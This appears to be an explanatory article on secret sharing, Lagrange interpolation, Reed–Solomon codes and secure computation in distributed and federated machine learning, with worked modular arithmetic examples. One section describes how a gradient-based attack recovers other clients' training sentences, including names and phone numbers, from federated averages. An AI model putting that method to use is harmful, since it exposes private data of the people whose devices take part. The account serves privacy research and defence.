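# Secret Sharing and Lagrange Interpolation in Distributed Machine Learning

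## What has to be protected when learning is spread over many machines

Secret sharing splits a piece of data among several parties so that a large enough group can restore it while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Lagrange interpolation is a formula that restores a polynomial, an expression such as 3 + 2x + x², from a handful of its values. The two are connected because any d + 1 values of a polynomial of degree d are enough to determine it, while d or fewer are not enough. In distributed machine learning, where many computers train one model together, engineers use this fact to hide data from the machines that process it and to finish a computation when some machines are slow or return wrong results. It also helps a server add up contributions from thousands of phones without reading any single one.

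Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until a measure of error called the loss becomes small. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. If a model with one parameter θ predicts y as θx, and its loss is the squared error, the gradient for a single example (x, y) is 2x(θx − y). At θ = 1, the example (1, 2) gives −2 and the example (2, 3) gives −4, so the average is −3. A training step moves θ against the gradient, and with a step size of 0.1, θ goes from 1 to 1.3. Large models are trained the same way but have millions or billions of parameters, so their gradients are vectors of that length. Two machines could each compute the gradient for one of the two examples, and a third could average the results without seeing either example.

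### Two ways of dividing the work

*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a coordinator that processes a dataset with the help of N workers, for instance rented machines in a data centre. The coordinator divides the data into K blocks. Each worker stores a piece, applies the same function to it and returns the answer. For training, the function is the gradient on one block, and the coordinator averages the K partial gradients. A worker's piece can also be a mixture of several blocks, which lets the coordinator construct the pieces with polynomials. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (2026) uses the same layout, in which the coordinator holds the dataset and has a separate link to each worker, and the workers do not communicate with each other.

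Federated learning trains a model on data that are already spread over many devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term for training on phones while the owners' photos and messages stay on them. In each round, a server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains on its own data and returns a model update, either a gradient or the change in the parameters after several local steps. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples. The variant with several local steps, federated averaging, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the synchronised method McMahan and colleagues compared it with. Fewer rounds mattered because they expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, and to take part only while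 charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, envisaged about 10,000 participants per step from a population of ten million.

Google has since used the technique for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, and Apple for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Other groups have trained on the records of several hospitals or the transactions of several banks. In Google's newest system, phones upload encrypted training data to isolated hardware on the server side, so it no longer fits the original description. Most methods for adding up updates assume the older arrangement, in which updates leave the device and the data stays on it.

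The two settings differ in whose data needs protection and from whom. In one, a coordinator owns the data and has reason to distrust the workers. In federated learning, the clients own the data and most need to protect it from the server that runs the training. McMahan and colleagues conceded that their design still required some trust in that server.

### Missing, colluding and dishonest parties

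Some parties fail to answer in time. Yu and colleagues cite measurements in which a small fraction of servers ran 5 to 8 times slower than average, which delays everyone else if the coordinator waits for them. Phones can also lose power or their connection. Such parties are called stragglers or dropouts, and S denotes the number of them that a method can tolerate while still delivering the correct result.

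Colluding parties perform every step correctly, so they do no visible damage, but they pool what they have received to try to work out data that none of them could see alone. T denotes the size of the largest colluding group that must still learn nothing. Protecting the data from such a group requires randomness rather than redundancy, since extra copies only give the colluders more to look at.

A dishonest party may send anything, whether from malice or because of a fault. The symbol A denotes the number of such parties a method can withstand. Withstanding them takes more copies of the work than withstanding missing parties, because the coordinator can see which answers are missing but not always which are wrong. If two workers compute the same number, the coordinator can lose one copy and still have the answer. But if the two copies arrive as 7 and 9, the coordinator knows only that one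 of them is wrong, and needs a third to tell which.

One machine can fail in more than one of these ways. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* assumes that the curious and dishonest workers all come from a group the coordinator already regards as unreliable, while any worker can be slow. In federated learning, the server itself may misbehave. Bonawitz and colleagues considered one server that follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, and another that lies to clients about which of them have dropped out. In their hardest case, the lying server can also read the memory of some clients.

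### What a model update gives away

McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update never contains more information than the data it was computed from, and usually contains much less. This is a weak assurance, because the information that remains may be exactly what the owner wanted to keep private.

Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. The model receives the last word typed as a vector with one position per vocabulary word, holding a 1 at that word and 0 everywhere else. The first layer multiplies this vector by a table of parameters, so only the typed word's parameters in that table affect the prediction, and the derivative of the loss is zero for the rest. With a vocabulary of "clinic", "lunch", "meet" and "tomorrow", a user who typed only "meet" and "clinic" produces a gradient with non-zero entries for those two words and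 zeros for the other two. Anyone who receives the update can see which words the user typed without any calculation. The update doesn't show their order, but a word such as "clinic" may be revealing enough on its own.

The server does not need that list, because a training step uses only the sum over all clients. With secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum, the server would learn only that at least one participant typed "clinic".

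Later attacks recovered much more than lists of words. *TIGER* (2026), itself an attack paper, describes how researchers first reconstructed images from gradients and then extended the methods to text. It warns that the failure of existing attacks in some settings may understate the real risk. Most attacks on text assumed a server that sees each client's gradient separately. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues removed that assumption in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (November 2026). Their attacker is an ordinary client who follows the rules and sees only what the server broadcasts to everyone.

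Such a client receives the parameters before and after a round. The difference, divided by the step size, is the average gradient G of all N clients. The client knows its own gradient g, so it can compute the average of the others as (N·G − g)/(N − 1). If three clients have gradients 2, 5 and 11, the average is 6, and the client with gradient 2 computes (18 − 2)/2 = 8, the mean of 5 and 11.

The attack then uses the leak from the keyboard example. Non-zero rows in the gradient of the input table show which tokens (words or pieces of words) occurred in the others' data. The attacker strings these tokens together into candidate sentences, preferring continuations that are fluent and that agree with the gradient of the model's output layer. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient it would have caused and checks whether that gradient is present in the average at one consistent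 strength. Sentences that pass almost certainly occurred in the others' data. The attacker subtracts their gradients from the average, which makes sentences that contribute less to it easier to detect, and searches again.

In one experiment, four clients each contributed 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens to the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word. Seven further passes that found new sentences brought the total to 100, none of them false. The attack sometimes recovered every sentence from small averages. It recovered up to 80.2% of sentences from averages holding up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the length of its internal vector for each token), a size at which the strongest earlier attack breaks down. Text recovered from a collection of Enron emails included names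 and telephone numbers. For the smallest set-ups, with 32 short sentences in the average, the attack took about a minute or less on one graphics processor.

Shrikanth and colleagues report that three earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly. That comparison is somewhat harsh on the strongest of the three, which by design cannot recover the last token of a sentence and so scores zero even for a near-perfect reconstruction. Their own method found a little over 40% of the sentences when 512 were in the average, and almost none in the largest aggregates. It also produced false sentences when the texts were long, and at 96 tokens only two thirds of the sentences it accepted were correct. The full attack depends on a particular model architecture, and a reduced version did worse on GPT-2. Adding random noise to the gradients stopped the attack at every noise level tested, but clipping the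 gradients (capping their size) made no difference.

The largest averages in the main experiments covered 65,536 tokens. A keyboard model that averages updates from 10,000 phones per round would exceed that tested range with just seven tokens per phone. Training across a handful of hospitals or banks is much closer to the range. Hiding the individual updates from the server would not stop this attack, because the attacker needs only their average.

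### Two strengths of secrecy

A party can hide a number by adding a random number to it. Suppose the secret x is a whole number from 0 to 16, and the random number r, called the mask, is equally likely to be any whole number in the same range. The sum x + r can still reveal something about x. A sum of 32 means that both numbers are 16, and a sum of 19 means that x is at least 3. The sender can prevent this leak by reporting only the remainder after dividing the sum by 17. If x = 5 and r = 14, the observer sees 2. Every possible secret is consistent with that 2 for exactly one mask. For example, x = 0 requires r = 2, and x = 3 requires r = 16. Since all masks are equally likely, the observer knows no more about x than before.

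Secrecy is unconditional, or information-theoretic, when the pieces reveal nothing about the data, regardless of how much computing power is available. For this kind of secrecy, Yu and colleagues require the pieces held by any T workers to have zero mutual information with the dataset, which means that the pieces and the data are statistically independent. They also need a finite set of numbers for the requirement to be meaningful, because it is impossible to draw a number uniformly from all the integers.

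Perfect secrecy requires a lot of randomness. The simplest protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues is perfectly private, but each pair of clients must exchange random vectors the same length as the model update. In their practical version, each pair agrees on a short seed and expands it into a long vector with a pseudorandom generator. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and keep those that leave a plausible update, but nobody knows how to do this in a feasible time. This kind of secrecy is called computational, and it lasts only as long as the underlying problem stays hard.

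Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that much of public-key cryptography, which lets two parties agree on a key over an open line, relies on problems that are believed to be hard, with good reason but without proof. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies did not name the algorithms. Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, though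 Hurst read the same wording and was less sure.

Bonawitz and colleagues assume 256-bit public keys in their cost estimate, the same size as the curves Valsorda worries about. If this kind of key agreement were broken, anyone who had recorded the messages of a past training round could remove the masks years later. An unconditionally secure mask doesn't carry this risk, but it protects only against groups of up to T parties, and a larger group may be able to remove it with almost no computation. Real systems also tend to combine unconditional and computational security. In the practical protocol, the shares are unconditionally secure but travel through the server under public-key encryption, which is only computationally secure.

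### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Arithmetic modulo p keeps only the remainder of each result after division by a fixed number p. With p = 17, the sum 12 + 9 = 21 becomes 4, the difference 4 − 9 = −5 becomes 12, and the product 5 · 7 = 35 becomes 1.

That last product also shows how to divide. Since 5 · 7 = 1, the number 7 serves as 1/5, so dividing by 5 means multiplying by 7. For example, 3/5 = 3 · 7 = 21, which becomes 4. Here 4 is the only number in the set that gives 3 when multiplied by 5 (4 · 5 = 20, which becomes 3), and it is unrelated to the decimal 0.6.

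Every number except zero can be a divisor here only because 17 is prime. Modulo 12, the multiples of 4 are 0, 4 and 8, so no number multiplied by 4 gives 1. Modulo a prime p, the products of a non-zero number a with 1, 2, …, p − 1 are all different. If a·i and a·j left the same remainder, p would have to divide a·(i − j), and a prime cannot divide a product without dividing one of the factors. None of the p − 1 products is zero, so one of them must be 1. A set with exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division is called a field, and this one is finite because it has only p members. Secret sharing needs a field because interpolation divides by differences between points. Masks alone work with any modulus because they need only addition and subtraction.

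### Encoding real numbers

Gradients consist of fractions, many of them negative, and a finite field has neither, so the sender converts them to field elements with fixed-point encoding. With three fractional bits, the sender multiplies each number by 2³ = 8 and rounds to the nearest integer, which loses some accuracy. For example, 1.25 becomes 10, and −1.25 becomes −10, which the sender stores as p − 10, or 91 when p = 101. The receiver leaves values from 0 to 50 unchanged, subtracts 101 from larger ones, and then divides by 8. This encoding can represent numbers from −6.25 to 6.25 in steps of 0.125.

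Adding 2.5 and −1.25 means adding their codes, 20 and 91. The sum 111 becomes 10, which the receiver correctly reads as 1.25. Adding 4 and 3 fails because their codes, 32 and 24, add up to 56, which lies in the negative half. The receiver computes 56 − 101 = −45 and reads −5.625 instead of 7. This error, called wraparound, produces an ordinary number that gives no sign of the mistake, and in training it would push a parameter in the wrong direction. However, only the final result has to fit within the range that the codes can represent. If a third party adds −2, whose code is 85, then 56 + 85 = 141 becomes 40, and the receiver reads the correct total of 5.

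Choosing a modulus p large enough for the largest possible sum prevents wraparound. If each of 1,000 clients keeps its entries between −1.25 and 1.25, the encoded total lies between −10,000 and 10,000, and p must be at least 20,001. Bonawitz and colleagues instead clip and round the entries, then shift them to non-negative integers. If N clients send integers from 0 to M, a modulus of N·M + 1 is enough. For 1,024 clients with 16-bit entries, this is 67,107,841, so each entry takes up 26 bits and the message grows by a factor of 1.625. Their whole protocol increases traffic by a factor of 1.73 at that size, with about a million entries per update, so most of the extra traffic comes from the larger modulus and comparatively little from keys and shares. The guarantee holds only if every client stays within the agreed range. A single dishonest client can send any value the modulus allows and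 so shift the total to any other value, and masking prevents the server from telling which client did it.

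## Recovering a polynomial from its values

A polynomial of degree d has the form a₀ + a₁x + … + a_d x^d, so it has d + 1 coefficients, and d + 1 values are enough to determine them. For any d + 1 different points and any values at those points, exactly one polynomial of degree at most d takes those values there. Its degree can be less than d. For example, the only polynomial of degree at most 2 that takes the values 2, 4 and 6 at the points 1, 2 and 3 is the straight line 2x, which has degree 1.

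The statement holds for the real numbers and for any finite field. Separate proofs show that at most one such polynomial exists and that at least one does.

### At most one polynomial fits

A root of a polynomial is a point where its value is zero. Apart from the polynomial that is zero everywhere, a polynomial of degree t has at most t roots, a rule that Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2015), in *The Greatest Code of Them All*, call the "degree mantra". Their proof removes one root at a time. If r is a root of f, dividing f by x − r gives a quotient g, whose degree is one lower, and a remainder c, which is a plain number:

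f(x) = (x − r)·g(x) + c

At x = r, both f(x) and the product are zero, so c must be zero too. If s is another root of f, then (s − r)·g(s) = 0. Since s − r is not zero, g(s) must be zero, so every other root of f is also a root of g. Each division therefore removes one root and lowers the degree by one. After at most t divisions, we are left with a non-zero constant, which has no roots.

The proof relies on the fact that a product is zero only if one of its factors is. This is true in every field but not for every modulus. Modulo 12, the polynomial x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots: 1, 5, 7 and 11. At x = 5, its factors x − 1 and x + 1 are 4 and 6, and their product, 24, is 0 modulo 12.

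Suppose two polynomials of degree at most d take the same values at d + 1 points. Their difference also has degree at most d, and it is zero at all d + 1 points. A non-zero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots, so the difference is the zero polynomial and the two polynomials are the same.

### Lagrange's formula

To show that a fitting polynomial always exists, it is enough to construct one. Edward Waring discovered the usual formula in 1779, though it carries the name of Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who published it in 1795. For each point, it uses a polynomial that equals 1 at that point and 0 at all the others. With the points 1, 2 and 3, the product (x − 2)(x − 3) is zero at 2 and 3. At 1 it equals 2, so dividing it by 2 gives the required polynomial. In general, the polynomial for the point xᵢ is

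Lᵢ(x) = the product, over all other points xⱼ, of (x − xⱼ)/(xᵢ − xⱼ).

The denominators are never zero because the points are all different. If yᵢ is the value at xᵢ, the interpolating polynomial is

f(x) = y₁L₁(x) + y₂L₂(x) + … , with one term for each of the d + 1 points.

At each of the given points, every term except one is zero, and the remaining term equals the required value. Each Lᵢ is a product of d linear factors in x, so the sum has degree at most d.

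Suppose the values at 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 11 and 18. The formula gives

6·(x − 2)(x − 3)/2 − 11·(x − 1)(x − 3) + 18·(x − 1)(x − 2)/2,

which multiplies out to x² + 2x + 3. Anyone who needs only the value at 0 can skip the algebra and substitute x = 0 into the three polynomials. This gives the weights 3, −3 and 1, known as Lagrange coefficients, and the value is 3·6 − 3·11 + 18 = 3.

The same calculation works modulo 17, where the value 18 becomes 1. The weighted sum is 3·6 − 3·11 + 1 = −14, which is 3 modulo 17, as before. The first weight, 6/2, is still 3, because 1/2 is 9 modulo 17 and 6 · 9 = 54, which is 3 modulo 17.

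The weights depend only on the three points and the point where the value is wanted, so a coordinator can compute them before any values arrive. The same weights apply to every entry of a vector. If three workers each return a vector with a million entries, the coordinator multiplies the first vector by 3 and the second by −3, then adds both to the third. The weights always add up to 1, as 3 − 3 + 1 does, because interpolating three equal values must give that same value everywhere. Checking the sum can therefore catch arithmetic errors.

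### More values than necessary, and fewer

Suppose N parties each hold the value of the same polynomial of degree d at a different point, with N larger than d + 1. For x² + 2x + 3 modulo 17, the values at the points 1 to 5 are 6, 11, 1, 10 and 4. Any three of them determine the polynomial. If the values at 1 and 3 are missing, the weights for recovering the value at 0 from the points 2, 4 and 5 are 9, 12 and 14. The weighted sum is 9·11 + 12·10 + 14·4 = 275, which equals 3 modulo 17, the correct value. In general, a method that collects such values can tolerate any S = N − d − 1 missing parties.

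Someone who holds only d of the values cannot rule out any value at a further point, because any guess for that point brings the total to d + 1 values, and exactly one polynomial fits them. In the example, suppose an observer knows the values 6 and 11 at the points 1 and 2 but not the value v at 3. The value at 0 is then 3·6 − 3·11 + v, or v + 2 modulo 17. As v runs from 0 to 16, the value at 0 takes each of the 17 possible values exactly once.

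This leaves every value possible, but not necessarily equally likely. An observer who also knew that all three coefficients lay between 1 and 3 could work out the polynomial from the values 6 and 11, since only x² + 2x + 3 fits. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) therefore hides a secret as the value at 0 of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random.

The theorem also limits how similar two lists of values can be. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so their lists of N values differ in at least N − d places. The polynomial 2x² − x + 5 also takes the values 6 and 11 at 1 and 2. Modulo 17, its full list is 6, 11, 3, 16, 16, which differs from 6, 11, 1, 10, 4 in the last three places. In this example, one or two false values therefore cannot turn one valid list into another. This gap later makes it possible to correct false values as well.

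### Reed–Solomon codes

An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer list of symbols, the codeword, from which a receiver can restore the message even if part of the list is damaged. Reed and Solomon (1960), in *Polynomial Codes Over Certain Finite Fields*, took the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and sent the polynomial's values. The codewords of a Reed–Solomon code are the lists of values that polynomials of degree at most d take at N fixed points of a finite field. Each codeword has N symbols and carries a message of d + 1 symbols.

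Guruswami and colleagues list every codeword of a small code built from the nine polynomials of degree at most 1 modulo 3. The values of these polynomials at 0, 1 and 2 are 000, 111, 222, 012, 120, 201, 021, 102 and 210. Any two of these codewords differ in at least two places, so a receiver who loses one symbol can still identify the codeword. For example, if the first two symbols are 1 and 2 and the third is lost, only 120 fits.

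Reed and Solomon's example uses a field with eight elements, each standing for three bits. A message of three symbols becomes a codeword of eight, so 9 bits become 24, and any three of the eight symbols are enough to restore the message. Reed and Solomon proved this with linear algebra. Each received value gives one linear equation in the unknown coefficients, and any d + 1 of these equations have exactly one common solution.

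The minimum distance of a code is the smallest number of places in which two distinct codewords differ. For a Reed–Solomon code it is N − d, and no code that carries as many messages in N symbols can have a larger one. Suppose some code had a minimum distance of N − d + 1. Deleting the same N − d positions from every codeword would leave lists of d symbols that are all different. But with p possible symbols there are only p^d such lists, too few for p^(d+1) messages.

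This efficiency requires a field with at least N elements, to supply N different points. Shamir needed one more element because he reserved the point 0 for the secret, and he noted that a 16-bit modulus was enough for about 64,000 pieces. The requirement rarely matters in machine learning, where the modulus must usually be large anyway to prevent wraparound.

The message can also be the polynomial's values instead of its coefficients. Six blocks of data, used as the values at the points 1 to 6, determine a polynomial of degree at most 5, and its values at 7, 8 and 9 give three additional blocks. The set of codewords is the same as before, but the first six blocks of each codeword are now the original data, which a user can read without decoding.

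### Why copies cost more

A Reed–Solomon code protects against data loss with less storage than copying. To survive the loss of any L stored blocks, copying needs L + 1 copies of each of the K data blocks, or K·(L + 1) blocks in total, while a Reed–Solomon code needs only K + L. For six data blocks and three losses, copying needs 24 blocks and the code needs nine. Copying needs more because a copy of one block cannot replace a different block, while each additional coded block can stand in for any missing one.

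Storage systems use the same arithmetic. HDFS, Apache Hadoop's file system for large clusters, keeps three copies of each block by default, which adds 200% to the storage, according to Cloudera's *Introduction to HDFS Erasure Coding in Apache Hadoop*. Cloudera's *Data Durability* compares this with a Reed–Solomon code that adds three blocks to every six. The code stores nine blocks instead of 18 and survives the loss of any three. With three copies, the data is only guaranteed to survive two losses, since a third may destroy the last copy of a block.

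This comparison of guarantees slightly understates the reliability of copying. If three of the 18 blocks are lost at random, the chance that all three are copies of the same block is 6 in 816, or less than 1%. With luck, threefold copying can survive as many as 12 losses, while the code always fails at the fourth loss.

Coding also takes more work than copying. To replace a lost block, a system with copies reads one other block, while a system with this code reads six and computes the missing one from them. Cloudera warns that this puts extra load on processors and the network, and adds that copying needs fewer blocks when files are small. A file that fills a single block needs three blocks with copying and four with the code. Cloudera also points out that any machine holding a copy can start computing on the original data immediately. A machine that holds only an additional coded block has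 a mixture of six blocks, and whether it can do useful work on that mixture depends on the function it has to compute.

### The cost of interpolation

With n = d + 1 values, Lagrange's formula has n weights, each a product of n − 1 fractions. Computing them all takes a number of multiplications proportional to n², so the plain method is called quadratic. For a thousand values, that is one or two million multiplications.

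The classical fast method saves work because the terms of Lagrange's formula share most of their factors. The method splits the points into two halves. Every term from the left half contains the factor (x − xⱼ) for each point xⱼ in the right half, so the method adds up the left terms without those factors and multiplies the total by them once. It does the same for the right half, then splits each half again, down to single points. For n points, this takes about log₂ n rounds of splitting, and each round takes about as much work as multiplying two polynomials with n coefficients.

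The denominators come from evaluating another polynomial at all n points at once. *Fast Numerical Multivariate Multipoint Evaluation* (2023) credits Borodin and Moenck with a fast method for this, published in 1974. In *Fast In-place Algorithms for Polynomial Operations*, Giorgi, Grenet and Roche (2020) state that the full interpolation takes about 2.5·log₂ n polynomial multiplications. A version that needs almost no working memory takes about 105·log₂ n, some forty times as many.

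The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, multiplies two polynomials in O(n log n) operations, where the O means constant factors are omitted. Classical fast interpolation therefore takes O(n log² n). For 10,000 values, n² is 100 million and n log² n is about 1.8 million, though the constants narrow the gap. According to the Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue of codes, O(n log n) can be enough when the points suit the Fourier transform and the receiver only has to fill in values lost at known places. Shamir knew of the O(n log² n) methods in 1979 but considered the quadratic ones fast enough for managing keys.

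These figures are no longer the best in theory. In October 2026, OpenAI published a Fourier transform that needs O(n (log n)^(1−ε)) operations, with ε = 10⁻¹³. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now". According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), the company followed it on 24 November with a proof that the true operation count is about n·√(log n). The same exponent applies to multiplying polynomials over any field, so the bound for interpolation would fall to roughly n (log n)^1.5.

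Maier expects very little to change in practice. The proof counts only arithmetic operations, not the movement of data in memory, which takes up most of the running time of real programs. Even a perfect implementation could be at most four or five times faster on a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

In distributed learning, n is the number of parties whose answers the coordinator combines, and it is often small compared with the length of the vectors they send. With 20 answers of a million entries each, computing the weights for one point takes fewer than a thousand multiplications, while applying them takes 20 million. The coordinator cannot always prepare the weights in advance, since they depend on who answers. If any 20 of 30 workers might respond, there are about 30 million possible sets of weights, so it is easier to compute the right set once the answers are in.

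## Threshold secret sharing and computing on shares

A threshold scheme gives each of N parties a share of a secret, so that any T + 1 shares are enough to compute the secret, while any T shares leave every possible secret equally likely. The number T + 1 is the threshold. Shamir began with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, each group of five must lack the key to some lock that all the other scientists can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each scientist one number, no longer than the secret.

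### The secret as the value at zero

The dealer, who knows the secret s, picks a prime p larger than both s and N. The dealer then draws T coefficients a₁, …, a_T at random, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + … + a_T x^T modulo p.

Party i receives the share f(i). The secret is f(0), so nobody receives the value at 0.

Take p = 17, the secret 5 and T = 1. If the dealer draws the coefficient 3, the polynomial is 5 + 3x, and parties 1 to 5 receive 8, 11, 14, 0 and 3. Any two of them can recover the secret by interpolation. Parties 1 and 4, for example, use the Lagrange coefficients 7 and 11 and compute 7·8 + 11·0 = 56, which is 5 modulo 17.

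Party 1's share is 8, so on its own it knows only that s + a₁ = 8. Because the coefficient a₁ is random, party 1 cannot infer anything about the secret s from this equation.

Shamir's proof for general T uses the same counting argument. Suppose T parties pool their shares. For each candidate secret, exactly one polynomial of degree at most T fits both the candidate and the shares. The dealer draws each of the p^T possible lists of coefficients with the same probability, so every candidate would have produced these shares with probability 1/p^T. The parties therefore know exactly as much about the secret as they did before pooling their shares.

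The proof requires the dealer to allow 0 as a coefficient. If a₁ = 0, every party receives the secret as its share, but no single party can tell that this has happened. Excluding 0 would weaken secrecy, because party 1 could then rule out its own share, 8, as the secret.

Shamir proposed the scheme for guarding cryptographic keys and noted several useful properties. The dealer can create a share for a new party without changing the old ones. A more important person can hold several shares, so a company's president could sign a cheque alone while an ordinary executive would need two colleagues. The dealer can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, by adding to each share the corresponding value of a random polynomial that is 0 at 0. Adding 4x to the example polynomial gives 5 + 7x, and the shares become 12, 2, 9, 16 and 6. A thief who stole party 1's old share and party 2's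 new one would hold 8 and 2, and would compute 14 instead of the secret, 5.

George Blakley published a different threshold scheme in the same year. The secret is one coordinate of a point in space, and each share is a plane, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, passing through that point. Enough of these planes intersect only at that point, which reveals the secret. Shamir described the scheme as somewhat less efficient than his own, since describing a plane takes several numbers.

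### Encryption, copies and additive shares

Encryption also hides data, but whoever encrypts a file must then protect the key. Encrypting the key creates another key, which, as Shamir put it, changes the problem without solving it. Secret sharing uses no key and protects data by keeping the shares with different holders.

Copying a key protects it against loss but exposes it to theft. With five copies, the key survives the loss of any four, but a thief needs only one. With a threshold scheme using N = 5 shares and T = 2, the key survives the loss of any two shares, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three still learns nothing about it. Shamir recommended setting N = 2T + 1, as in this example, for keys.

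A simpler method, additive sharing, splits the secret into random numbers that add up to it. To share 5 among three parties modulo 17, the dealer might draw 9 and 14 for the first two and give the third 16, since 9 + 14 + 16 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17. Any two parties are missing a uniformly random number, so they learn nothing about the secret. With N parties, additive sharing therefore protects the secret against up to N − 1 colluding parties, but recovering it requires every share, so the secret is lost if one party's disk fails.

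Additive sharing and Shamir's scheme both recover the secret as a weighted sum of shares. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) describes them this way, with weights of 1 for additive sharing and Lagrange coefficients for Shamir's scheme. (MPC stands for secure multiparty computation, in which parties compute a result from inputs they keep private.) Designers usually choose additive sharing when most of the parties might collude, and Shamir's scheme when they can count on an honest majority.

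Shamir's scheme needs extra storage to provide secrecy. Each share is as long as the secret, so ten parties that share a one-gigabyte model store ten gigabytes between them. A Reed–Solomon code needs far less space but doesn't keep the data secret. For archives, the owner can encrypt the data and secret-share only the short key, but this doesn't help parties who want to compute on the data without decrypting it.

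### Several secrets in one polynomial

Packed sharing, which Franklin and Yung introduced, reduces this overhead by storing K secrets at K different points of the same polynomial. Suppose the secrets are 5 and 7, placed at the points 0 and −1 (which is 16 modulo 17). The dealer picks at random a polynomial of degree at most 2 with these values, such as 5 + 3x + 5x². The five parties receive 13, 14, 8, 12 and 9, so each party still stores only one number for both secrets.

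One share reveals nothing about the secrets, because for any pair of secrets there is exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 that takes those values at 0 and −1 and the value 13 at 1. Three shares determine both secrets, while two only narrow down the possible pairs. Interpolation from the points 0, 1 and 2 gives f(−1) = 3f(0) − 3f(1) + f(2), so parties 1 and 2 can work out that the second secret equals three times the first plus 9. Each secret on its own could still be any number from 0 to 16, but only 17 of the 289 possible pairs remain.

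A polynomial of degree d that holds K secrets hides them completely from any T = d − K + 1 parties, and recovering them all takes d + 1 shares. Between these two thresholds, each additional share reveals more about the secrets, so cryptographers also call the method ramp sharing. An ordinary sharing of degree 2 protects its secret against two colluding parties, but packing two secrets into the polynomial reduces this to one. The dealer can restore the original protection by raising the degree by K − 1, but recovery then requires K − 1 more shares.

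### Sums need no communication

Suppose the same five parties also hold the shares 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 of the secret 4, which another dealer hid in the polynomial 4 + 2x. Each party adds its two shares, and the sums are 14, 2, 7, 12 and 0. These are the values of 9 + 5x, the sum of the two polynomials, so the parties now hold shares of 5 + 4 = 9. None of them sent a message or learned either secret.

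Parties can also multiply a secret by a public number. If each party triples its share of 5, the results 7, 16, 8, 0 and 9 lie on 15 + 9x, whose value at 0 is 15. To add a public number, each party adds it to its share. Parties can therefore compute any weighted sum of secrets with public weights, and they communicate only to reveal the result. The sum of two polynomials has random coefficients if either polynomial does, so the new shares are as safe as the old ones.

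Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson observed in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (1988) that this works for any T up to N − 1. They also observed that it covers multiplying a vector of secrets by a public matrix, since each entry of the result is a weighted sum.

Parties can add two packed sharings, or multiply all the secrets in one by the same public number. To multiply each packed secret by a different public number, they treat the public numbers as values of a second polynomial, of degree K − 1, and multiply the sharing by it, which raises the sharing's degree by K − 1.

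### Products raise the degree

If each party multiplies its share of 5 by its share of 4, the results are 14, 3, 4, 0 and 8. They are values of the product polynomial

(5 + 3x)(4 + 2x) = 20 + 22x + 6x² = 3 + 5x + 6x² modulo 17.

The value at 0 is 3, which equals 5 · 4 = 20 modulo 17. But the degree has risen from 1 to 2, so recovering the product takes three shares instead of two. If parties 1 and 2 treated the polynomial as a line, they would get 2·14 − 3 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17 rather than 3. Multiplying by another shared secret would raise the degree to 3. In general, a product of m secrets has degree m·T, and once the degree reaches N, even all the parties together cannot recover the result.

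The product polynomial's second, less obvious defect is that its coefficients are not random, because it is a product of two polynomials of lower degree. Suppose the parties publish their five product shares so that everyone can learn the product, 3. Party 1 interpolates 3 + 5x + 6x² and factors it as 6(x − 4)(x − 15). One of the original polynomials must be a multiple of x − 4 and the other a multiple of x − 15. Party 1's original shares, 8 and 6, determine the multiples. Only two pairs of secrets fit, (5, 4) and (11, 8), whereas the product alone would have left sixteen.

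### Bringing the degree back down

Ben-Or and colleagues' BGW protocol repairs both defects after each multiplication by randomising the product polynomial and then removing its higher-degree terms. Kalai's (2025) lecture notes, *The BGW Protocol*, present the same steps. They are easiest to follow with three parties and T = 1, as in the example, where the product shares are 14, 3 and 4.

First, each party secret-shares zero using a random polynomial of degree 2T with no constant term. Suppose the three polynomials are 2x + 5x², x + 7x² and 10x + 3x². Each party adds the three values it receives to its product share. The polynomials sum to 13x + 15x², so the parties now hold values of 3 + x + 4x², namely 8, 4 and 8. The constant term is still 3, and the other coefficients are random as long as at least one party chose its polynomial at random.

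Next, the parties remove the term 4x² to leave 3 + x. Interpolation gives each coefficient as a weighted sum of the longer polynomial's values, so each value of the shortened polynomial is also a fixed weighted sum of those values. The shortened polynomial's value at 1 is 9 times the first share plus the second plus 8 times the third, or 9·8 + 4 + 8·8 = 140, which is 4 modulo 17.

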